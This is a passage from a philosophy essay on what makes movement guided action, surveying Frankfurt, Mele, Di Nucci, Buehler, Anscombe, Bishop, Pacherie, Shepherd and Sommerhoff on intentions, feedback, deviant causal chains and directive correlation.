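Frankfurt thought that many creatures besides people can be active or passive with respect to their own movements, and his example was the spider. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, describes a jumping spider that guides its legs as it walks towards its prey, but does not guide them when they contract on touching something toxic. The lecture slides *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* break Frankfurt's reasoning into steps, which come to this:

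1. Some of a spider's movements are its own doing, and others merely happen to it.
2. The contrast in human lives is the same one.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So intentions cannot explain the contrast in spiders (from 1 and 3).
5. So intentions cannot explain it in people either (from 2 and 4).

The third step is open to doubt. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we are sure spiders lack intentions and refers students to research on spider cognition.

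The second step is probably weaker, because two things can share a general feature but have it in different ways. Kelley compares control to colour, since anything coloured must be some particular colour, such as red or blue. If guidance is like that, an intention could put a person's movement under her guidance, while something simpler does the same for a spider. The argument would still show that intentions are not essential to action in general, but not that they are irrelevant to human action.

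It also leaves room for simpler goal representations. A spider that walks towards a fly might have an inner state that represents the fly's position, even if it has never decided anything. Buehler notes that Alfred Mele, a leading causal theorist, allows low-level representations of movements to help produce action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the spider's goal-directed activity from both involuntary behaviour and intentional action. Frankfurt's view is similarly graded. According to Aguilar, it ranges from a spider spinning its web to a person casting a vote.

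### The driver who coasts downhill

Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car is rolling downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the car is still under the driver's guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively. Likewise, the body's mechanisms for correcting movement may never need to act. On this view, behaviour is purposive because certain causes would affect it if its success were in danger.

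Suppose the driver is happy with any speed between 40 and 60 kilometres an hour. He will brake above 60 and accelerate below 40. The car rolls at 50 all the way down, so he presses neither pedal. A driver asleep in an identical car on an identical hill presses neither pedal either. But if the hill had steepened and the cars had reached 70, only the first driver would have braked.

The first driver's loop is closed throughout. He keeps registering the speed, and his "command" depends on it, although the speed never reaches a value that requires a different command. A household thermostat is in the same state whenever the room's temperature is between its two switching points. So a system can have closed-loop control without correcting anything, as long as its measurements *would* alter its commands if they were different. Frankfurt writes that no "negative feedback" might occur in such a case,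 but he seems to mean that no error might occur, since a reading that shows no error is still feedback.

A third driver is awake, with his foot near the brake, but he is deep in an argument with his passenger and hasn't looked at the road or the speedometer for a minute. He could brake, and would if he noticed that the car was going too fast, but he isn't monitoring its speed, so he has no working loop. By Frankfurt's wording, he probably isn't prepared to intervene if necessary, because he wouldn't find out that intervention was necessary.

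Later guidance theorists have tended to emphasise the ability to intervene and leave out the monitoring. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci writes that agents need not be doing anything to have guidance over their movements, provided they are in a position to intervene. He wants guidance to be passive because the definition of action would be circular if control were something agents did and an action were whatever they controlled. But monitoring doesn't have to be a further action. A driver's eyes and brain can register his car's speed without his setting out to measure it. Frankfurt himself says that we do not normally guide the compensating mechanism's activity, and that this activity *is* our guidance when we act. A guidance theorist can therefore require a working monitor without making the definition circular.

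The coasting driver's purpose still involves feedback, so he is a counterexample only to the stronger claim that purposive behaviour must actually be corrected. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) comes close to that claim when it describes signals from the goal that modify behaviour in its course. Frankfurt requires only that the agent be ready to correct the movement, but this does not account for ballistic actions such as tossing paper at a bin.

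Frankfurt's argument for readiness is also hard to reconcile with his objection that causal theories put the difference between actions and mere movements outside the movements themselves. The attentive driver's car rolls exactly as the sleeping driver's does, and the difference lies in a mechanism that is not affecting the car. Frankfurt can fairly reply that this mechanism is present while the car is moving. That preserves his point about timing, but not the idea that actions differ in themselves from other movements.

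### Does the driver need an intention?

Mele objected in 1997 that Frankfurt's description of the driver already includes the kind of mental state Frankfurt wanted to do without. The driver, whom Mele calls Al, is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and he could not be satisfied with them unless he had some desire or intention about how the car should move. It is natural to say that Al is coasting because he wants to, and to understand "because" causally. Normally, if Al had not wanted, intended or decided to coast, he would not have coasted. Mele thought a causal theorist could hold that some such state helps cause the coasting and that the coasting would not be purposive without it.

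Di Nucci replies that Mele has shown only that one *can* attribute an intention to coast to Al, when he needs to show that one *must*. Al might intend only to get home, and let the car roll because coasting takes him there. He would then have no intention to stop coasting, but it doesn't follow that he intends to continue, and the absence of an intention is not a mental state that could cause his action. Di Nucci adds that a follower of Davidson can't substitute the intention to get home for the intention to coast. On Davidson's theory, the agent's belief must represent the action under the description that makes it intentional, and Al's belief that driving will get him home doesn't represent what he is doing as coasting.

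Di Nucci also borrows an argument about omissions from Carolina Sartorio. A bystander fails to jump into the water to save a drowning child. Sartorio argues that this is because he did not form an intention to jump in, not because he formed an intention to stay out. If coasting is a matter of not braking, Al might similarly coast because he lacks an intention to brake.

Di Nucci seems right that Al needs no intention to coast. But granting that Al intends to get home concedes more than it seems to. Something has to make it acceptable for the car to roll along the road at 50 and unacceptable for it to slide towards a ditch. In Di Nucci's version of the story, Al's intention to get home does this, so it plays much the same part as a reference value. It also affects whether Al brakes, even though on this occasion he doesn't. Had he wanted to stop at a friend's house halfway down the hill, he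 would have braked on the same road and at the same speed.

So a weaker form of Mele's point about satisfaction still holds, namely that Al must have some goal by which the car's course can count as good enough. Di Nucci denies that an action must have a mental state with closely matching content among its causes, and that such a cause is enough for action. He doesn't deny that intentions may play some causal role in action, or that causal mechanisms make up guidance. His view is therefore fairly close to that of a causal theorist who asks for a looser match.

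### Whose guidance is it?

When the light fades, a person's pupils widen. The adjustment compensates for a change outside the body, and a mechanism in the body is ready to make it, so it counts as guided behaviour. But the person hasn't done anything. Frankfurt therefore asked when guidance belongs to the agent and not just to "some local process going on within the agent's body". On his account, a feedback mechanism may be enough for purposive behaviour but not for action.

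Complex behaviour is not always guided by the agent. Aguilar mentions anarchic hand syndrome, in which a patient's hand apparently guides complex actions that the patient does not own. A person can also want a result without guiding the behaviour that produces it. In one of Kelley's examples, someone with a gurgling stomach forms the aim of digesting. Her body digests her lunch very reliably, but not because of her aim. In another, a patient intends to kick her leg, and a mind-reading doctor who wants to fulfil her intention immediately taps her knee. The doctor is skilled enough to have produced the kick despite many obstacles. The patient's aim helps to explain the kick, but the doctor controls it.

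Kelley concludes that an agent's aim must explain the success either through the agent's own body and mind or through something outside that the agent is using as a means. If the patient had known about the doctor and planned to kick by way of his tap, both of them would have controlled the kick. The aim must also belong to the agent and not merely to a part of it. Kelley leaves open exactly what makes an aim the agent's own, so part of Frankfurt's question remains unanswered.

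Readiness to intervene is certainly not enough. One critic of guidance theories describes a physiotherapist who moves a patient's arm up and down with a loose grip. The patient could stop the movement whenever he liked, and lets it continue. This is the coasting driver again, with a physiotherapist in place of gravity, yet the movement is plainly something that she is doing to him. Guidance theorists have proposed extra conditions, but several of them fail to exclude the case:

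- Zhu suggests that the agent must also have an intention, though not as a cause. The patient may well intend his arm to go up, and the physiotherapist is still the one lifting it.
- Di Nucci has suggested that the agent must be in a position to know what the movement is. The patient knows perfectly well.
- Pollard counts habits as an agent's own because they are part of its history and come easily to it. A patient who has visited every week for years has a long and effortless history of sitting there while somebody moves his arm.

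A better repair is to require that the agent's own motor system, which plans and corrects bodily movements, controls the movement. In a 1998 experiment by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod, people moved a pen in a straight line towards a target while seeing only a screen, not their hand. On some trials the experimenters added a small bias, so people had to curve their movement slightly to make the line look straight on the screen. They did this without noticing. They became aware of a mismatch and started to compensate deliberately only when the bias was larger. This fits Frankfurt's picture quite well, since most corrections go unnoticed and the person can take conscious control when needed. But the same critic points out that the small corrections make sense only because the person intends to reach the target. As with Al, an intention sets the goal that determines what needs correcting,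 so the theory is again close to a causal one.

Frankfurt's view also faces a problem when someone other than the agent is ready to intervene. In a 1969 thought experiment, Frankfurt imagined a man, Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain act and will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones performs the act for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is morally responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Di Nucci, who makes the act the killing of a man called Smith, argues that Frankfurt's 1978 essay undermines this conclusion. The argument requires Jones to kill Smith whether or not Black intervenes, but if Black had taken over, Jones would not have guided the killing, so it would not have been his action. Di Nucci adds that Black seems to have a part even in the killing that Jones carries out unaided,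 because Black could have corrected it. This strange result is a reason to doubt that being ready and able to correct something amounts to guiding it.

### Buehler's answer: the executive system

Buehler uses psychology to explain what makes guidance the agent's own. His main example is a macaque searching bushes for raspberries. The monkey guides its attention from place to place, but when a bright object suddenly appears at the edge of its view, the object captures its attention. In *Explicating agency*, Buehler argues that people have a capacity to guide their visual attention and that the executive system constitutes this capacity. The executive system is the psychological system that coordinates information and activity from different parts of the mind.

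Buehler lists three functions of the system. Switching means leaving one task and starting another. Maintenance means keeping relevant information active in working memory, the short-term store people use during a task. Inhibition means suppressing habitual responses and distractions.

In the macaque's search, the executive system activates a picture-like memory of a berry. The visual system compares this template with the objects in view and gives each location a priority, and attention goes to the one with the highest. If there is no berry there, attention moves to the next most promising location. When an object matches the template well enough, the search ends and the system can switch to reaching. This is much like Miller, Galanter and Pribram's loop of testing and operating, except that the template also helps choose where to look next.

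Some of Buehler's best evidence comes from cases where a memory interferes with a search. Soto and colleagues asked people to keep one item in mind, such as a red circle, while they looked for another, such as a green diamond. If a red circle appeared among the distractors, it drew their attention, and they searched more slowly and less accurately. So an item can be in working memory, and influence where a person looks, without guiding the search. Olivers and Eimer found that a memorised colour had twice as much effect on the search when people could not predict whether the search or the memory test would come first. They attributed this to people having to give central resources to both items. Buehler infers that guidance involves allocating these resources, not just having something in memory.

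Other experiments examine each of the three functions separately. Walther and Fei-Fei had people alternate between searching a display and reporting the colour of its frame, and people did worse on the second task only when they had less than 200 milliseconds to switch. Oh and Kim found that people searched more slowly while remembering the positions of four squares. Lavie and colleagues found that people shifted their attention to distractors more often while doing calculations or making up random numbers.

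These experiments are good evidence that visual search draws on a limited capacity that memory and arithmetic also use. On their own, they don't show that this capacity guides the search, since damage to the part of the brain that first processes visual information would also ruin a search. But such damage would disrupt captured attention too, whereas Buehler argues that capture doesn't need the executive system. The executive system is therefore a good candidate for what separates the two kinds of attention shift.

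It is less clear why guidance by the executive system should count as guidance by the monkey when guidance by the pupil's reflex does not count as guidance by a person, since both are parts of an animal. Buehler answers that the executive system coordinates the other parts in pursuit of the individual's goals, much as a mountain guide chooses a peak, brings the right equipment and keeps the party on its route. This account predicts which mental tasks will disrupt a search and distinguishes a memory that guides from one that distracts, so it does more than rename guidance. But the phrase "the individual's goals" assumes some of what needed explaining. An executive system could conceivably pursue goals that its owner disowned, as an anarchic hand does on a smaller scale. Buehler's best reply might be that if a system coordinated all of a creature's perception, memory and reasoning, it is hard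 to see what else in the creature could disown the system's goals.

The account is also hard to apply to the spider. Buehler's evidence concerns primates, and for other animals he only conjectures that in every agent some central structure, not necessarily a psychological one, unifies the agent's capacities when the agent guides what it does. Even for primates, he does not claim to have shown that all action involves executive control.

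Wu, who rejects Frankfurtian accounts of guidance, reverses Buehler's order of explanation in *Movements of Mind. Post 2*. Wu treats attention itself as the guidance present in every action, because any agent has to select some of what it perceives to act on. Mattei (2025) applies guidance to groups in *Joint Guidance*, arguing that people act together only if they exercise a capacity to guide jointly. On this account, the capacity consists in representing one another's tasks and feeling committed to the shared activity.

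### Knowing what one is doing

The critic who described the physiotherapist doubts that any mechanism of correction distinguishes action from mere movement, and turns instead to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing and why, without having to observe themselves. Someone crossing a road knows that she is crossing it to reach the supermarket, and that she is going there to buy food. This practical knowledge is knowledge of how the steps of the action serve its end. The action expresses this knowledge, which does not come first and set the action off. The patient has no such knowledge of his moving arm, and knows that it is going up because he can see and feel it.

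Practical knowledge also covers many of the automatic actions that led philosophers to guidance theories. A person buttoning a shirt may not have thought about it or formed an intention to do it, but if somebody asks, she can say at once that she is getting dressed.

Anscombe's idea partly resembles a reference value. If someone means to make one kind of tea but absent-mindedly spoons another into the pot, the mistake is in what she did, not in her idea of what she was doing. Similarly, when a room is colder than its thermostat's setting, the room's temperature has to change, not the setting. But practical knowledge is not a measurement, and Anscombe's account does not require anything to compare the tea in the pot with the tea the person wanted.

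The main weakness of this alternative is that it does not account for the spider. Buehler objects that Anscombe's test for intentional action, whether a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, cannot cover animals that never give reasons. Anscombe's followers could accept this and reply that she was describing intentional action, which spiders may lack. But they would still have to explain how a spider that walks differs from a spider whose legs contract, and readiness to correct the movement seems a more promising explanation of that difference than practical knowledge.

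## The causal view: an intention guides the movement it causes

The readiness to correct a movement that Frankfurt describes requires a goal, and an intention is the obvious thing to supply one. On the standard causal theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes it, a person acts intentionally when her movement is caused in the right way by mental states that make sense of the action from her point of view. Davidson at first counted only desires and beliefs as such states, but most philosophers of action now treat intentions as a separate kind of state, with its own role in planning ahead and in starting and guiding movements.

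The theory includes a causal condition because people can have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. A man who owes his aunt a visit may visit her only because it started raining as he passed her door. Davidson argued that a causal link to the action makes one of these reasons the one he acted on.

An intention represents a goal, so the causal view implies that a goal representation is enough for goal-directed action if it causes the movement in the right way. Causal theorists have spent about fifty years trying to explain what counts as the right way.

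### The right result by accident

In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd takes an example from Alfred Mele. A philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. His intention caused the result he intended, but he did not knock the glass over intentionally.

Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In Davidson's version, a climber intends to let go of a rope to rid himself of another man's weight, and the intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. The accident can also come later, as in Roderick Chisholm's example of a nephew who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. This case is easier to handle, because the nephew's plan did not include hitting a pedestrian. The philosopher's plan may have been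 no more detailed than "knock over the glass", and the shaking hand did not depart from that plan.

The same sort of accident can happen with a thermostat. Suppose turning the dial to 20 degrees shorts the wiring behind it and starts a slow fire in the skirting board, which happens to warm the room to 20 degrees. The set point represents 20 degrees, and setting it caused the room to reach that temperature, but the thermostat did not control the temperature. Behaviour is therefore not goal-directed just because a representation of the goal caused it, even when the result matches the representation perfectly.

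Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right way, and suggested that the theory gives only necessary conditions for action. Alvin Goldman thought that describing the right way was a job for science. Others gave up on the theory. Frankfurt thought such cases unavoidable if the causes of an action may be over before the action starts, and Di Nucci regards them as a symptom of a deeper fault. But most causal theorists have tried to describe the link between intention and movement more fully.

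### Sensitivity to what the agent intends

The philosopher's hand would have shaken in the same way if he had intended to knock the glass towards the window instead of the door, so Christopher Peacocke's 1979 proposal excludes the case. According to *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd 2021), Peacocke required a one-to-one function between the intention and the behaviour. Somebody who reaches for a glass 30 centimetres away moves her hand 30 centimetres, and if she had meant to reach 40, she would have moved it 40. The shaking hand does not meet this requirement, and neither does the burning thermostat, since the fire would have warmed the room to 20 degrees even if the dial had been at 16.

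Peacocke's condition requires sensitivity to the goal but does not require feedback. A catapult whose range varied exactly with its setting would be sensitive in this way without measuring where its stones landed.

Erasmus Mayr, whose objections Shepherd discusses, thinks the sensitivity condition is too strict. He borrows the case of a baseball pitcher who tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. The pitcher's control may be so coarse that intending 69 or 71 would have made no difference, yet he moved his arm intentionally. The condition could be revised to match ranges of intentions with ranges of movements. Mayr replies with the case of two men who intend to wiggle their ears, and whose ears then wiggle. The first can wiggle his ears, but only in one way. The second lacks the ability, and his intention causes the movement by some deviant route. In both cases the ears would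 have stayed still without the intention, and the movement doesn't depend on the intention in any finer way. So either both men meet the condition or neither does, although only the first acted.

The condition also seems too lenient. Suppose that the further the philosopher intends to knock the glass, the more the thought upsets him and the harder his hand shakes, so that the glass always travels exactly as far as he intends. The movement varies exactly with the intention, but he has no more control over his hand than before. The coincidence is far-fetched, but a definition of action should not depend on it never happening.

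Another kind of causal chain, which John Bishop called "heteromesial", runs through a second agent. An example is Kelley's mind-reading doctor, who taps a patient's knee as soon as the patient intends to kick. If the doctor taps harder when the patient intends a harder kick, the patient's leg is as sensitive to her intention as anyone's, so Peacocke's condition wrongly classifies the kick as her own action. Forbidding every chain that passes through another person would exclude too much, because a patient with an artificial arm still moves it herself when a technician holds together the ends of a broken wire inside it.

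### Feedback to the agent's own system

Bishop's *Natural Agency* (1989) keeps a sensitivity condition and adds two more. According to Aguilar, the intention must keep influencing the behaviour throughout, which Bishop calls sustained causation, and there must be feedback about how the behaviour is going. Bishop thought sustained causation was more central to control than sensitivity. To show that it was not mysterious, he explained it in engineering terms. When someone forms an intention to make a simple movement, her motor system temporarily becomes a servosystem, a negative-feedback mechanism whose function is to produce or maintain the intended behaviour.

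Bishop therefore does require feedback, and his account better explains what is wrong with the shaking hand. Nothing compares the hand's position with the glass's, so the hand would not follow the glass if somebody moved it, even if the force of the shaking varied exactly with the intention. If the hand did follow the glass wherever it went, it would be much harder to deny that the philosopher was knocking the glass over.

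Requiring a feedback loop does not rule out the doctor's case, because the doctor could watch the patient's leg and tap again whenever a kick fell short. That loop would serve the patient's intention, but the doctor's brain would make the corrections. Bishop therefore requires that "the agent's own central mental processes" register the feedback and respond to it. The kick fails this requirement, but the artificial arm's movement can meet it, because the patient sees where the arm is going and adjusts.

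Taken strictly, Bishop's feedback condition excludes ballistic actions. Aguilar treats these as exceptions, in which the agent starts the movement and leaves the rest to luck and the world. Shepherd objects to Bishop's sensitivity condition because someone might be able to carry out one plan well in many circumstances but be unable to carry out any variation on it. For example, a pianist who has learned a single piece by rote, at a single tempo, can surely control her playing of that piece. Shepherd thinks that Bishop has described something valuable, but that it is closer to general skill than to control over what one is doing now.

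Mele's account gives intentions more functions. In a 1992 passage quoted by Aguilar, Mele describes intentions as states that initiate and sustain intentional action, guide and monitor behaviour, and help to coordinate it over time. A 1989 paper by Fred Adams and Mele is part of the same effort to explain action by an agent's whole system. Monitoring involves feedback, and Mele assigns some of it to mechanisms separate from the intention. But his list describes what people ordinarily take intentions to do, and it doesn't follow that every intention performs all these functions in every action. On this view, feedback is therefore a normal part of guided action, but not clearly necessary in every case.

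The shaking hand case shows that guidance is the intention's most important job. The philosopher's intention initiates the shaking, and may also sustain it if he stays upset, but does not guide it. The doctor case is harder. If the doctor follows the patient's intention from moment to moment, and stops when she changes her mind, then her intention initiates the kick, sustains it and in a sense steers it. To explain why the kick still isn't her action, Mele needs something like Bishop's requirement about whose mental processes receive the feedback. Some cases may have no clear answer, since, as Shepherd notes, citing a 1994 paper by Mele and Paul Moser, the line between intentional and unintentional action is vague for many kinds of action.

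### Three levels of intention

Elisabeth Pacherie, a French philosopher, thought that deviant chains were a problem partly because causal theories left out the states between a person's intention and her movement. In *Intentions* (2019), Mylopoulos and Pacherie restate and revise the three-level model of intention that Pacherie had proposed about a decade earlier.

A man who decides at breakfast to water his neighbour's plants that evening has a distal intention, which is an intention about a future action. It prompts him to plan steps such as finding the key. When he stands in front of a fern, holding a watering can, he forms a proximal intention to water this plant now. Motor intentions then specify the movements of his arm and hand in a form his muscles can carry out.

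Earlier theories with two kinds of intention generally assumed that the distal intention had finished its work once the proximal one took over. In Pacherie's model all three levels go on controlling the action, and each involves a different comparison:

| Level | What it monitors | What it compares this with |
|---|---|---|
| Distal intention | The course of the action, including side effects and changes of plan | The agent's reasons for acting |
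| Proximal intention | The situation as the agent now perceives it | The immediate goal |
| Motor intention | The fine detail of the movement | The movement that the motor goal requires |

If the can leaks onto the neighbour's piano, the man has a good reason to stop even if he is watering the fern perfectly, because he was trying to do the neighbour a favour. If the water misses the pot, he notices and moves the can. As the can gets lighter, his motor system adjusts his grip automatically, much faster than he could think about it. The levels correct different errors on different timescales, rather like the stacked controllers in Powers's theory, though Pacherie's upper levels also have to satisfy standards of rationality.

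Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that many deviant chains lack a motor intention. In one example, John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but seeing his beloved so overcomes him that he goes weak and sinks to his knees. His intention caused him to sink, but not by way of a motor intention to kneel. The same diagnosis fits the philosopher's hand, and also the patient's leg, which the doctor moves by triggering a reflex. Feedback plays a large part in controlling actions in their model, but they use the missing link in the causal chain, rather than feedback, to distinguish an accident from an action.

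But a deviant chain can contain a motor intention. Suppose the philosopher's intention makes him so nervous that his mouth goes dry, and he reaches for the glass to drink and clumsily knocks it over. The motor intention in this chain is to grasp the glass. Mylopoulos and Pacherie require "appropriate" motor intentions, and this one is presumably not appropriate, but the word "appropriate" brings back part of the original problem. Shepherd makes a similar complaint about Wu, who explains control in terms of intentions that direct "appropriate" links between attention and movement.

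Whether a motor intention is appropriate depends on how one level shapes the next, and the 2019 revision helps most on this point. An intention to pick up a cup does not settle which grip to use, how hard to squeeze or how to angle the arm. Mylopoulos and Pacherie therefore hold that a higher intention biases the lower one without fully determining it. The higher intention makes a range of movements more likely, and perception and context settle the rest, probably with the help of attention.

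Mylopoulos and Pacherie also propose an intermediate stage, the motor schema, to explain how a thought that one could put into words can direct a state that only the motor system can use. A motor schema is a stable outline of a type of movement, with some values left open. The schema for reaching might leave open the distance to the target and the speed of approach. People learn to connect these schemas with "executable action concepts", which they acquire by performing the actions themselves. A figure skating fan may know exactly what a triple salchow is, but if she has never skated, she has no concept that could initiate one. Perhaps a motor intention is appropriate when it fills in a schema that the agent has learned to connect with what she intends. This condition excludes the nervous reach for a drink without requiring the intention to fix every detail.

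The revision also relaxes the original model's account of motor representations, which relied on the idea that knowledge could not influence the visual system for action. Newer evidence suggests that what people know about an object, such as the usual size of a familiar brand of matchbox, can affect how they grasp it.

Chiara Brozzo has objected that motor intentions are not really intentions, because they are not fully accessible to consciousness and don't interact freely with beliefs. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that higher intentions constrain which motor intentions form, and that the three levels of monitoring normally catch any mismatch that develops later. In this reply, feedback both corrects the movement and keeps the levels consistent with one another.

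### Control as repeatable success

Shepherd asks how often the agent would succeed instead of looking for a special mechanism between intention and movement. He thinks actions are too varied for any single mechanism to distinguish them all.

His example is Frankie, a hopeless batter who shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. Frankie did just what he intended, but if the ball had come in an inch higher or a little faster, he would probably have missed. Shepherd concludes that control is a matter of succeeding repeatedly and flexibly. An agent's degree of control over a goal is her rate of success across a suitable set of circumstances, in all of which a plan that includes the goal helps to cause what she does:

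degree of control = successes ÷ circumstances

Suppose Ana and Ben each toss a ball of paper at a bin in the same 100 circumstances, which vary a little in the distance, the lighting and how tired they are. Ana succeeds in 90 and Ben in 20, so Ana's degree of control is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.2. Neither can correct the paper's path after letting go. Cleo carries her paper to the bin and watches it all the way, but she trips now and then, and she also succeeds in 90. Ana and Cleo have the same degree of control, although only Cleo uses feedback. Feedback may explain why an agent's degree of control is high, but it is not part of how Shepherd defines control. The definition does include the agent's plan, so Shepherd's account requires a goal representation but not feedback.

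To decide whether a success was deviant, Shepherd asks whether it is within the agent's normal range in such circumstances, and whether the causal route that produced it usually leads to success. The plan must also be among the causes. Suppose the philosopher's situation is varied 100 times by moving the glass slightly. His shaking hand would knock it over in 5 of these cases, and a deliberate movement would do so in 95. The shaking is an unreliable route, so the success was deviant. The same test distinguishes Mayr's ear-wigglers, because only one of them could repeat his performance.

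The mind-reading doctor is a harder case for this account. If he never fails, the patient's intention leads to a kick in every circumstance. Shepherd could accept that the patient controls the kick, much as people gain control by using tools. But a doctor who decides for himself to tap her knee is not much like a tool, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the two.

The results also depend on which circumstances go into the set. If somebody turns on a fan in most of the 100 circumstances, Ana's score might drop to 30. Shepherd accepts this, and says that the set should be large and suit the question, and that we should specify what varies and what stays fixed. An agent therefore has many degrees of control and no single true one. That is reasonable for comparing dart players, but whether the philosopher knocked over the glass intentionally shouldn't depend on anyone's interests. So for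 particular events, Shepherd starts from the actual circumstance, fixes everything relevant about it, and varies the rest in realistic ways.

Sarah Paul, in *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd, 2021), points out that this misclassifies many standard examples. The climber's grip and the philosopher's glass are good examples partly because the result is so easy to produce. If the glass is right beside the man's hand, almost any tremor will knock it over. The shaking might then succeed in 98 circumstances out of 100, so it would count as a reliable route and the success as non-deviant.

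Shepherd replies that a real case of easy success is non-deviant. He thinks that people who find the jittery spill deviant are comparing it with a more controlled spill, even though the plan did not specify how to spill. Paul suggests that it matters whether the content of the plan explains the movement by making sense of it or by unnerving the agent. Shepherd answers that this distinction does not apply if both ways would produce the same behaviour in every slightly different circumstance.

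But a deliberate nudge and a tremor would differ if the man changed his mind halfway through, because he could stop only the nudge. Shepherd's measure doesn't capture this difference because it keeps the plan the same in every circumstance. Bishop's account does better because it includes what would happen if the intention were different.

Kim Frost, the other critic, argues that whoever builds the set may already be relying on a sense of which cases are deviant. In the example of the philosopher's glass, the tremor is unreliable if the glass's position varies by up to a metre across the set, but hardly ever fails if it varies by only a centimetre. The natural reason for choosing the wider range is that someone in control of his hand could cope with it, but that reason assumes an idea of control that the set was supposed to provide. Frost concludes that Shepherd has moved past the problem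 of deviance without solving it. Shepherd partly agrees, but thinks the problem needs no solution beyond showing how to get past it.

Frost also doubts that intentional action needs much control. Suppose a man with advanced Parkinson's disease fires clumsily into a dark room, hoping to hit his victim. He has little chance of success, but if he kills the victim, the murder seems intentional. Shepherd replies that moral judgements should not settle what counts as intentional. That is fair, but we can think the man killed on purpose without blaming him. Success rates seem to be a better measure of how much control someone has than of whether they were acting.

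### What receives the feedback

If success rates cannot replace an account of how intentions guide movement, causal theorists still need an account like Bishop's. Aguilar raises two challenges to it. The first is to identify the source of guidance. Aguilar thinks it implausible that a single mental state such as an intention could receive feedback, process it and send back corrections. If the whole servosystem does this, one can ask which part does the processing, and then ask the same about that part. If the agent's central mental processes do it, Bishop must explain what they are. Otherwise they look rather like the unanalysable agent he wanted to keep out of his theory.

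The regress seems less threatening than Aguilar suggests. A thermostat subtracts one number from another without needing a smaller controller inside it to understand the result. Similarly, an intention could supply the reference value while another mechanism did the comparing. It is harder to explain why a particular comparison counts as the agent's own. Bishop's requirement about central processes gives the right verdict on the doctor but leaves this unexplained. Buehler's account of an executive system is one attempt to explain it.

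Aguilar's other challenge is to identify the action that the agent is guiding. Causal theorists usually pick out an action by matching an event with the content of the intention. But a guided movement changes as the agent corrects it. If the content is very specific, each correction takes the movement further from what the agent intended. If the content is loose enough to allow every correction, it no longer picks out the finely adjusted movement the agent made.

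Control theory suggests a partial answer. A thermostat's set point stays at 20 while the heater's power goes up and down, and these changes aren't considered departures from the goal. An intention can similarly specify the result exactly while specifying little about how to reach it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie's schemas, with their open values, also allow the details to change while the type of action remains the same. This works less well when the manner of moving is the point, as it is for a dancer. Her intention has to represent how she moves too, and it must somehow allow corrections to her balance without allowing a different dance. Aguilar mentions Pacherie's earlier proposal that an intention's content changes as the situation unfolds, but considers it still schematic. He nevertheless expects some causal theory to succeed, because he thinks that philosophers who reject causal mechanisms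 leave unexplained how anyone guides a movement at all.

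## The behavioural view: goal-directedness is a pattern that needs no inner goal

On the behavioural view, a system that keeps reaching the same end is directed at that end, whatever the mechanism. Causal theorists, by contrast, locate guidance in an agent's intentions and motor system.

The best reason for holding this view is that very different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, describes a cheetah chasing a gazelle, which would have turned whichever way the gazelle jumped. An amoeba also hunts, following the chemical traces of smaller single-celled creatures and engulfing them. A neutrophil, a type of white blood cell, chases bacteria too, though this protects the body rather than feeding the cell. Only the cheetah could have anything like an intention, yet all three pursue something. Fulda adds that a complete account of the cheetah's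 nerves and muscles would explain how it made a particular turn, but would leave out that it would have found another way to close on the gazelle if that turn had failed.

This argument has the same gap as Frankfurt's argument from spiders, since the three hunters might share a general feature but have it in different ways. Still, anyone who thinks one kind of mechanism is essential has to show why.

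### Braithwaite and Sommerhoff

The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), called the pattern plasticity. Behaviour is plastic if it would lead to the goal in a variety of circumstances, and the wider the variety, the more plastic the behaviour. Tugby explains in *Teleology* that the variety includes different environments as well as different starting positions. The heater on a timer brings its room to 20 degrees only in ordinary weather, whereas a thermostat with integral action does so in any weather its heater is strong enough to offset.

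Plasticity alone seems too easy to achieve, since even the thick-walled room with the stuck heater has it. Gerd Sommerhoff had already proposed a stricter condition, directive correlation, in *Analytical Biology* (1950). It requires the response to vary with the circumstances so that the goal is still met.

To put this formally, let c be a starting condition from some range C. Let E(c) be the circumstances that follow from it, R(c) the system's response, and F(E, R) the outcome of the two together. The response is directively correlated with the circumstances, with respect to a goal condition G, if

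1. E(c) and R(c) both vary as c varies over C;
2. F(E(c), R(c)) satisfies G for every c in C;
3. for some c and c′ in C, F(E(c), R(c′)) does not satisfy G.

The third clause means that the response has to affect whether the system reaches the goal. If it had made the response that suited some other condition, the system would sometimes have missed the goal.

Suppose a snake strikes at a frog and hits it if the strike is within 5 degrees of the correct direction. When the snake sees the frog, the frog's position c may be 20 degrees to the left, straight ahead or 20 degrees to the right.

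| | Frog on the left | Frog ahead | Frog on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strike to the left** | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| **Strike ahead** | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| **Strike to the right** | Miss | Miss | Hit |

The snake strikes wherever the frog is, so the actual combinations of frog position and strike always fall on the diagonal. All three clauses hold for the snake, but the thick-walled room fails the first because its heater never responds. Sommerhoff used the term "coenetic variable" for the shared cause of the circumstances and the response, which here is the frog's position a moment earlier.

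The definition does not require feedback. The snake cannot correct its strike, but the strike is still directively correlated with the frog's position. A heater with a thermometer on the outside wall qualifies too, even if it never measures the room's temperature. The definition also does not mention any inner state that represents the frog. If Sommerhoff was right, representing a goal and using feedback, as the thermostat does, are merely ways of producing the pattern.

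### Nagel, the ball and the pendulum

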